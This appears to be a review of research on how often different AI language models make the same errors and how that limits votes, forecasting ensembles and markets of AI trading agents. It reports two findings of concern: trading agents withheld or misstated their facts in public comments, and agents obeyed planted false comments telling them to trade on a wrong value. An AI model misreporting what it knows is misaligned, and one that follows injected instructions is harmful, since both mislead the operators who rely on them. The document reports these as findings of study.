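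|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the balls correctly | About 80% right | More than 99.9% right |
| Everyone reads the balls backwards | About 20% right | Less than 0.1% right |

Private guessing makes the result worse here. The majority then reflects all the misread balls instead of only the first few, so the group is almost certain to be wrong even though nobody copies anyone.

In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues hid the counts so that agents chose independently, and split each model's agents into two groups of 720. The two groups made nearly identical recommendations. Part of this similarity comes from averaging over so many agents, and human groups were only slightly less alike. But if a model were consistently biased towards certain songs, a second group of its agents would repeat the bias instead of exposing it.

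Using several different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

Letting agents see each other's answers does not reliably correct errors they share. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from outside if it already found that answer plausible. Another agent with the same training is especially likely to supply such an answer.

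## How alike the errors of AI models are, and why

Whether AI models can correct one another depends on how often separately built models make the same mistake. Researchers have measured this on exams, estimation problems and forecasting questions, and have usually found much more overlap than chance would produce. The cause of the overlap is harder to identify, because some of it comes from the questions themselves and would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

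### Choosing the same wrong option

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM and one run by the AI company Hugging Face. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

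| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if both picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agree more often than the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Random guessing is a low standard, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every question, 75% of wrong answers go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the third. When two models are both wrong and choose independently with these probabilities, they will pick the same option about 60% of the time, as the pairs on HELM did. A tempting option still harms a vote, because wrong votes concentrate on it. But it may tempt people too, in which case the agreement reveals little about what the models have in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

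*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) reports an even higher figure for newer models. It tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the rate for pairs of models, the rate expected by chance is 33%. If it is the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option, the chance rate is higher, at 67% for questions that only two models got wrong.

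A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points better than their average of about 75%, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. It lost to the top four partly because it gave equal weight to Gemini and Command R, which was right 58% of the time. Correlated errors also made the vote much less accurate. If the errors had been independent, a majority of models with these accuracies would have been right about 98% of the time.

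Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. This inference is weak, because if fifteen people chose options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Errors in numerical estimates

Models' errors overlap even on numerical questions, which have no list of options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* analyses 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. With errors measured in powers of ten, the correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models.

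Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered independently around the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Three rounds of debate brought the agents closer to agreement without making them much more accurate. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error common to a model's answers hardly changed. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but the mixed team did no better than a team of copies of its best member.

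All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This may be a reasonable response to uncertainty, since an estimator who is unsure of a quantity should guess nearer the middle of the range. When the researchers fitted a correction to some of the questions and applied it to the rest, it moved the estimates even further towards the middle. The tendency accounted for only about 17% of the common error. The rest could still include errors about facts that none of the models could have known, since a surprising answer makes every sensible estimate wrong in the same direction.

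### Luck in forecasting errors

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The three pairs of models had error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

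But this measure counts luck as error. If an event has an 80% chance of happening and doesn't happen, everyone who gave the right probability has an error of 0.8 in the same direction. Let $q$ be the best probability that anyone could give with the information available, $o$ the outcome, and $n_i$ the amount by which model $i$ misses $q$. The model's error is then

$$e_i = p_i - o = (q - o) + n_i$$

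and the term $q - o$ is the same for every model. If it has variance $V$, and the models' own misses are independent with variance $S$, the error correlation is $V/(V+S)$.

Suppose every event has a chance of either 0.8 or 0.2, so that $V = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Each model reports a probability that is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently and with equal chance, so $S = 0.04$. The error correlation is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, slightly higher than Spiro's, even though these models have no shared error. The average of many such models would be almost exactly $q$, the best possible forecast. Yet the effective number of forecasters would never exceed 1.25, because the formula counts the randomness of the outcomes as an error that averaging failed to remove.

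Human forecasters' scores on the same questions give some idea of how much luck is in Spiro's figures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Forecasters can't expect to score below the variance in outcomes that their information can't predict, so the variance due to luck was at most about 0.084 for the community.

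Spiro's figures imply that the models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163 and an average covariance of about 0.125. Luck adds the same amount to both, so subtracting that amount from each shows how much correlation remains.

| Variance due to luck | Remaining error correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.084 | 0.52 |
| 0.100 | 0.40 |
| 0.125 | 0.00 |

If the models had had all the community's information, the remaining correlation would be about 0.5, or more if the community itself could have done better. But the models had only each question's title and background and what they retained from training, while the community could follow the news as long as a question was open. The effects of news the models lacked count as luck, so even the best possible forecasts from their information would probably have scored worse than 0.084. If those forecasts would have scored 0.125, the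 correlation provides no evidence of shared error.

Spiro compares the models' error correlation with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work found among human forecasters. This comparison is fair only if the two sets of questions involve similar amounts of luck. If luck has a variance of 0.084 here, two people who each score 0.15 will have an error correlation of about 0.56, even if their misjudgments are independent and unbiased.

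The models' lean towards "Yes" is much better evidence of shared error. Their forecasts were 7 to 14 percentage points too high on average, while luck would usually shift the average over 568 questions by less than two points. The models seem to have started with too high an estimate of how often such events happen. Lack of news does not explain the lean, because a forecaster who knows only that frequency can still be right on average.

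### Shared training data

Researchers can investigate why models make similar errors by changing what the models share. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) did this with small models that made different predictions about the same people from loan and census records. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own random sample of the same size. The researchers then compared the number of people every model got wrong with the number expected if the errors were independent.

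Training the models on the same records usually made them fail the same people more often. Their accuracy was almost the same whether or not they shared records, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population contain much the same patterns. By that logic, two companies could train language models on separate web pages and still get similar errors, if both collections reflect what people commonly write.

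Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results with larger pretrained models. They used CLIP, an image model trained on a broad collection of web data, to build detectors of earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. These detectors failed on the same photos less often than detectors trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's broad training kept the detectors from learning quirks of the celebrity photos. So a shared component can make errors less alike if the models would otherwise all learn from one narrow dataset.

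These experiments show that shared data can make errors more alike, but they don't show how much of the similarity between today's language models' errors comes from shared data. A direct test would be to train several language models from scratch on text with a known amount of overlap.

Spiro offers indirect evidence that models inherit errors from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, the Metaculus community's average errors in five subject areas correlated at 0.87 with the models' average errors. But five areas is a very small sample, and the humans and models were forecasting many of the same events, so luck would move their averages in the same direction here too.

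### Tuning, architecture and capability

Preference tuning makes a single model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares a version of Qwen3-14B that was only pretrained with one that also had instruction and preference tuning. Each version answered each of 200 questions ten times. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.3 groups of similar wording before tuning and 3.6 after.

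Error correlation can rise because answers become less varied, even if the error they share stays the same. Begin and colleagues saw error correlation rise from 0.56 to 0.80 after tuning, but the shared error may not have grown. If the shared part of the error has a variance of 1, a random part with a variance of 0.79 gives a correlation of 0.56, and one of 0.25 gives 0.80. Tuning could therefore have produced the whole increase by removing about two-thirds of the random variance. A single answer would then be more accurate than before, while the average of a great many answers would be just as accurate. Researchers can distinguish this from a real increase in shared error by reporting the size of the shared error as well as the correlation.

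The evidence on architecture is also hard to interpret. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and that sharing a developer added about 7 points. But models with the same architecture often belong to one family and may also share training data. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so comparing them can't show what that common design contributes.

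The Fermi study found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than others. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models grouped more by ability than by company, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. However, their measure included agreement on correct answers, so accurate models would group together even if their errors were unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on about 81% of four-option questions, compared with about 40% for two that are each right 58% of the time.

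Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only wrong answers, and still find that more accurate models make more similar errors. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models, whether or not they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference is about 5 points. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 2025 with a different measure. Ross and colleagues raise a related concern in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

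Better models may be converging on the same view of the world, including the same misconceptions. But their errors may also look alike because they now get straightforward questions right, and the questions they still miss have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, while the models' real errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random. Models that correctly answer a question with a wrong key would still be marked as making the same error.

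| True accuracy of each model | Agreement when the key marks both wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 85% | 60% |
| 95% | 89% |

Better models agree more in this example because both are often marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The 3% is only an illustration, and mistakes in the key are unlikely to explain all of Kim and colleagues' result, since even weak models on the leaderboards agreed more than chance would predict. In the Fermi study, an audit flagged 5.5% of questions as possible mistakes in the key, but removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%. A few mistakes in the key matter little for small models because they make so many real errors, but the problem should grow as models improve.

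Errors in human ratings can also make models' errors look more alike than they are. In their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against the researchers' own hand ratings. Error correlations were typically around 0.65. If the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model that judged it fairly would appear to have made the same error.

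### Hard questions

Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will have correlated results even if nothing else connects them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author (Garg) with the original study, reanalysed the two leaderboards to account for this. It used a method from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then looked for agreement beyond what those estimates predict. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

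But the method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a shared error can make a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models, which did badly on different questions. They also prove that an analyst who allows for enough hidden factors like difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent.

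Jo and colleagues therefore leave open what caused the agreement on HELM. They are more confident that some models on the Hugging Face leaderboard share errors because of their origins. Those models fell into two clusters that seemed to match who had built them and how. The clusters did not match the models' overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) also found little pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond overall skill. The largest remaining pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali was testing whether particular groups of questions tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together, so this result is compatible with models failing on the same hard questions.

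Correlated errors harm a vote equally whether they come from hard questions or similar models, but the remedy depends on why a question is hard. Two of the ten hardest questions about Colombian law concerned a 2014 resolution whose text the models had not received, and another concerned a 2024 court ruling too recent for their training data. Supplying these documents would help more than adding another model. One of the ten had a misprint in an answer option, "thirty percent (10%)", which neither remedy would fix.

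Some shared errors clearly come from the models rather than from mistakes in the answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were false.

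### What a different model adds

Most of these studies find that the models' errors only partly overlap. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted 500 calculation problems, and the correlations between their results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Even these correlations are partly due to some problems being harder than others.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

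Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, though, so rejecting them was not an error.

Even when a different model makes different errors, the gain can be small. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

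$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

One study compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. It used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

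The formula helps to explain why. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts 15% of false claims reduces that share to 8.1%. An operator who switches to another company's model for diversity can therefore lose the whole benefit if the new model is even a few percentage points less accurate.

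## Experiments with markets of AI agents

Models that make the same mistakes on exams might still form a useful market, because traders can learn from one another's trades as well as cancel out one another's random errors. Researchers have begun to test this with markets of AI agents. The results look contradictory at first, mainly because the information given to agents differed greatly between experiments.

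### Markets with separate facts

In Galanis's markets, three agents traded on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would pass 1 million, and each agent had only part of this information. Each fact had an even chance of being true, independently of the others. The agents knew these odds and which facts each trader could see, and each started with £1,000. They took turns in a fixed order in an LMSR market, with one trade per round for three, six or nine rounds.

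In the Easy version, a Yes share pays 1 if at least two of the three facts are true. All three are true, but each trader knows only one. The first trader knows that its own fact is true, so the answer is Yes unless both of the others are false, which has a 25% chance. It should move the price to 0.75. The second trader can infer from this price that the first fact is true, because the right price would have been 0.25 if it were false. The second trader also knows that the second fact is true, so it should move the price to 1, and the third trader then has no reason to change it.

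| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Yes share pays 1 if | At least two facts are true | All three are true | All three are true | Exactly two are true |
| Facts that are true | All three | The first two | All three | All three |
| Each trader knows | One fact | One fact | One fact | Two facts |
| Price after each trade, with perfect reasoning | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
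| Average of separate forecasts | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Final price if nobody learns from the price | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All four securities are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem, rational traders will reach the right price in every version. But some versions test pooling better than others. In Medium, the last trader knows that the third fact is false. That is enough to determine the answer, so a correct final price shows only that the last trader used its own information.

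Hard is a much better test, because a trader who ignores the others would leave the price at 0.25 when the right price is 1. The first trade is also easy to misread, because the market opens at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and even a first trader with good news lowers the price to 0.25. Later traders have to realise that a first trader with bad news would have lowered it to 0.

### The dirty faces puzzle

Very Hard is a version of a well-known puzzle about dirty faces, which is also told with hats. Three girls each wear a red hat and can see the other two hats but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red, then asks each girl in turn whether she knows the colour of her own. The first says no, so she must see at least one red hat. The second also says no. If the third girl's hat were white, the second would have known that the red hat the first girl saw was her own. The third girl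 therefore knows that her hat is red.

In the market, a share pays only if exactly two of three facts are true, and each trader knows every fact except one. The first trader knows that the second and third facts are true, so the share pays only if the first is false, and the right price is 0.50. If both of those facts had been false, it would have moved the price to 0, so the other traders can infer that at least one is true. The second trader knows the first and third facts, and it also prices the share at 0.50. If the third fact had been false, the second trader would have known that the second was true and moved the price to 0 or 1. The last trader, who knows that the first two facts are true, can therefore conclude that the third is also true and the share is worthless.

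The last trader has to learn this from a price that has not moved. If the market opened at 0.50, none of the earlier traders needed to trade.

In the Very Hard version, two traders know each fact, whereas only one does in the other versions. Very Hard also demands much deeper reasoning, so a worse result there can't be attributed to the overlap in evidence.

### What the agents did

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models in twelve teams. Eight of the teams each consisted of three copies of a single model. In the median market, the correct answer had a probability of almost 1 in Easy and Medium markets, 0.73 in Hard markets and 0.50 in Very Hard markets. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models available. Three teams each consisted of copies of a single model, and the fourth had one of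 each model.

| Share of markets ending | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January, all teams** | | | | |
| Within 0.1 of the right price | 69% | 69% | 44% | 19% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.50 | 4% | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| More than 0.9 from the right price | 6% | 15% | 26% | 30% |
| **April, frontier teams** | | | | |
| Within 0.1 of the right price | 81% | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 66% |
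| More than 0.9 from the right price | 0% | 0% | 19% | 10% |

The frontier models did better than the earlier models in the first three versions. In the Very Hard version they found the right price no more often, but they were confidently wrong much less often, and two-thirds of their markets ended near 0.50. This is safer for the traders, but an observer learns nothing from such a price, since each trader would have forecast 0.50 alone. Models released since April may do better.

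Teams of identical models did pool separate facts. Each frontier team played 36 markets in each version. Even if the mixed team had succeeded every time, the three teams of identical models must have found the right price in at least 80 of their 108 Easy markets and 38 of their 108 Hard markets. Common training therefore does not stop a market from combining what its traders separately know when their facts are independent, as they were here.

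Some successes in Easy may have been lucky, though. Galanis prints the reasoning of one trader that correctly put the probability of Yes at 0.75, then planned to buy about 534 shares. This would take the price to 0.995, which the trader described as "still below my true belief". By its own estimate, it should have expected to lose about £65 on the trade, whereas it could have expected to make about £13 by buying 110 shares. The answer was Yes, so the mistake pushed the price towards the truth. Each version used only one set of facts, so the answer in Easy was always Yes and overbuying Yes shares was never punished.

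The price paths help separate skill from luck. Prices in the more capable January teams followed the ideal prices closely in Easy and Medium. Prices in the least capable teams drifted to about 0.75 in both Hard and Very Hard, although the right prices were 1 and 0 respectively. Galanis attributes this to noisy trading.

In the first wave, a wider spread of capability scores within a team had no detectable effect on the average or median error. It helped only among the worst markets. At the 80th percentile of error, a spread ten points wider was associated with a logarithmic penalty about 0.5 lower, a small reduction given that the penalty in failed markets could exceed 30. Only four teams mixed models, and the spread measures differences in the models' capability, not in their training.

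Letting the agents post public comments did not help either. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and the agents withheld or misstated their facts more often in the harder versions. A trader who will trade again can profit by keeping a fact secret, so an operator who wants to know which documents the agents have read should probably not rely on their comments.

This experiment shows little about shared error. The company was fictional and the agents knew the correct odds, so false beliefs from their training text could not mislead them about its sales. Copies of one model could still fail at the same step of reasoning, but Galanis measured how accurate the final prices were, not how closely the agents' mistakes matched.

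### Markets with nothing private to pool

Begin and colleagues gave their agents no private facts. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question came with the right answer and one wrong answer. In three rounds of trading, each agent saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence.

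A simple program then placed the bet. If an agent's confidence $c$ was higher than the price $p$ of its chosen answer, the program spent a fraction $c - p$ of the agent's money on that answer, up to 95%. For example, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45 at a price of 0.50, which would move the price to about 0.68. A rational trader with the same belief and enough money would have kept buying until the price reached 0.95. Agents kept their winnings from one question to the next, so those that did well early had more influence later.

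The agents nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1, whether or not they were likely to be right. They therefore bet about as much on misconceptions as on things they knew, so the market worked rather like a vote weighted by wealth.

To measure error correlation, Begin and colleagues recorded each agent's answers to 50 questions as a list of ones (wrong) and zeros (right), and correlated the lists. The average correlation was 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. These agents traded in markets alongside others instructed to bet against the truth, and all could see the price, so herding may account for some of the correlation. But when copies of Llama answered alone, the correlation was still 0.59, so they tended to make the same mistakes even without seeing one another's trades.

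The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Begin and colleagues report 67.6% as the result for ten honest agents, but one of their tables gives it for nine honest agents and one that bet against the truth. Two other runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. The margins of error are several points wide, so these results don't show that the market was worse than one agent.

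Markets of five agents were right 67.6% of the time, and markets of forty were not visibly better, at 69.6%. If the agents' errors had been independent, a majority vote of eleven agents with this accuracy would have been right about 92% of the time.

This setting is hard for a market because the agents have no separate facts to combine, so the market could help only by cancelling noise. The authors also acknowledge that TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions may inflate the correlation.

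### How stable the correlation is

Using different models reduced the correlation. Begin and colleagues compared Llama with small models from three other developers, all answering alone. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, but only if no two of them share a model. If five were copies of Llama and five were copies of Qwen2.5, the study's figures would imply an average correlation of about 0.49, making the ten equivalent to about 1.9 independent agents.

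Larger models given the same evidence can be more alike than this. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Combining the models improved accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, compared with the roughly 9 points that independent errors would have allowed. The paper attributes most joint failures to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence the system retrieved. Some of the correlation therefore comes from what the models read, and replacing a model would not remove that part.

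Correlation can also change a great deal when training stays the same. Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.3 to 1.0. This lowered the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.3%. In another test, giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as between different models, without reducing accuracy.

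So sharing a model does not always produce a value of 0.70. The roles may be the more useful finding, since they require no extra resources, but the gain in market accuracy from 70.4% to 73.2% was well within the margin of error.

### Preference tuning and the accuracy of a group

The best evidence that training itself affects correlation comes from comparing versions of one model before and after preference tuning. Begin and colleagues did this with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, using direct preference optimisation, and the correlation rose sharply in both sizes. It also rose in a second comparison, from 0.18 to 0.64, where the two versions differed only in the tuning step. But the untuned version in that comparison was right only 54% of the time on questions with two options, which is close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated.

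A higher correlation does not necessarily make the group worse, because tuning can also make each agent more accurate. Suppose ten agents vote on each question, and the share choosing an answer serves as its probability. If each agent is wrong with probability $a$, the Brier score of this forecast with $N$ agents is

$$a^2 + a(1-a)\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

The table applies this formula to the reported accuracies and correlations.

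| | 8B before tuning | 8B after | 70B before tuning | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one agent | 64.4% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Effective number of ten agents | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Brier score of ten agents' vote share | 0.265 | 0.293 | 0.216 | 0.180 |

Tuning made the group's forecasts worse with the smaller model and better with the larger one, even though the effective number fell with both. The effective number compares a group with its own members, so it can fall while the group improves. Someone choosing between a tuned and an untuned model should therefore directly compare the accuracy of a group of each.

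None of this shows how tuning affects a market whose agents hold separate facts. A tuned model might give more predictable answers and still use its own documents well. Other traders might even find it easier to learn from predictable ones.

### Traders who read the same commentary

In the 64-scenario test described earlier, Ross and colleagues also measured how similar the seven models' trades were after removing each model's response to mispricing. The rest of each model's trading could reflect recent price movements, volatility or analysts' views, which the scenarios also varied. This remaining behavior was more similar among more capable models. Capability explained roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs of models, while coming from the same company made no detectable difference.

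These remainders may not be errors, since two traders who both respond sensibly to a favourable analyst will also have correlated remainders. A weak model that trades erratically will correlate poorly with every other model, so the correlation could rise with capability just because better models are less erratic. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so they are weaker evidence for a trend than 21 independent pairs would be.

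Ross and colleagues then simulated a market lasting 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders saw a noisy signal of this value, while other traders bought and sold at random. They gradually replaced the random traders with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, using one model at a time and five runs per condition.

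The price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced more of the traders who knew nothing. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini came closest because it traded most aggressively whenever the price was wrong. Shared training did not prevent a benefit here, but replacing uninformed traders with any reasonably informed ones should have helped. The experiment changed the share of informed traders, so it does not show what happens when a market simply adds more copies of the same model.

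In the last experiment, every agent read eight false comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only AI agents traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with only random traders. Every AI trade had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trades did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

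The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, and that instruction explains much of the pricing error. An agent that obeyed would price the asset at about 77 to 80 when it was worth 100, and at about 92 to 96 when it was worth 120. Traders with nothing else in common would make the same error if they all obeyed. The experiment shows that comments can lead these models to abandon a good signal, which matters for anyone who lets them trade on public news, but it does not show that shared training made the outcome worse.

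Ross and colleagues ran each of these conditions only three times, and each market contained copies of a single model plus any remaining random traders. A mix of models might have behaved differently, but it probably would not have helped much, because models from two companies all followed the false comments to some extent. Giving agents different sources might have helped more.

### Bubbles in mixed markets

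Some markets misprice an asset even when every trader knows enough to calculate its value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets that each contained twenty copies of one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept prices near the true value, while Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that prompts encouraging or discouraging particular trading habits could make such bubbles larger or smaller.

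Mixing models does not reliably prevent bubbles. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put six agents in markets where the price depended on the agents' own price forecasts. The same mixture of models sometimes settled on the right price and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents came from models that formed bubbles by themselves. More capable models adapted to trend-following traders by following the trend too, so a different model can learn to join in an error it would not have made alone.

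These agents' bubbles show that models that answer independently when alone may not stay independent in a market that rewards them for predicting each other. The bubbles are not failures of information aggregation in the sense of Galanis's experiment, because the agents had no separate facts to combine.

### Telling shared evidence from shared training

The experiments of Galanis, Begin and Ross are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Identical agents pooled facts when each had a different one, gained nothing when they had only the same question, and erred together when they all read the same false commentary. But no experiment varied the overlap in the agents' evidence separately from the overlap in their training, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes to a market's failures.

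Luo and colleagues come closest to a design that could isolate the causes of error. They vary the agents' documents and underlying models, both separately and together. But each agent submits one forecast and one stake, so no agent learns from a price. They also had a different aim, which was to match the accuracy of centrally trained methods without access to the agents' private information.

A more direct test would change the Easy market slightly so that each agent learns its fact through a coloured signal, with red for true and green for false. Claude 3.5 reversed such signals in Hansen and Lee's experiment. The table shows what would happen if some agents did the same while each assumed that everyone, itself included, had read the signals correctly.

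| Agents who reverse the signal | Price after each trade | Average of separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| The first | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.58 |
| The first two | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The correct price is 1. The market recovers from one reversed signal, whichever agent makes the mistake, but two are enough to send the price to 0. With two or three reversals, the market price is further from 1 than the average of separate forecasts, even though every agent still has its own independent fact.

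An experimenter could run this market with three copies of one model, and then with three different models that reverse signals equally often. If each model reversed its signal in 20% of markets, the price would be wrong in 20% of markets when the copies always reversed together, and in about 10% when the three different models reversed independently. The difference would show how much shared error reduces accuracy, because the agents' facts would be equally separate in both cases. The experimenter could then give two agents the same fact to measure how much shared evidence reduces accuracy.

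## Forecasting with several AI models

Someone who pays for forecasts from several AI models will want to know whether combining them beats using the best one alone. Beating the models' average performance is much easier, because averaging their probabilities never gives a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores.

### A crowd of twelve models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament in which 925 people made forecasts between October 2023 and January 2024. The researchers asked each model three times, usually within 48 hours of a question opening, and compared the median of all the models' answers with the median human forecast.

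The model crowd had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that chance could easily explain. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The evidence that the two crowds were equally accurate is fairly weak, though, because the test could only rule out a difference of more than 0.081, which is larger than the model crowd's advantage of about 0.05 over answering 50%.

Three of the twelve models beat the crowd, although Qian (2026), in *Nous*, cites the study as showing that the ensemble improved on every individual model. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 0.15, and the twelve models averaged 0.23. Still, the crowd was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model to trust. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that GPT-4 would come first, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

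The models also leaned towards "Yes", with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened. This gap is weak evidence of shared error by itself, because on 31 questions luck alone typically moves the share of Yes outcomes by 7 to 9 points. But Spiro later found the same lean on 568 questions.

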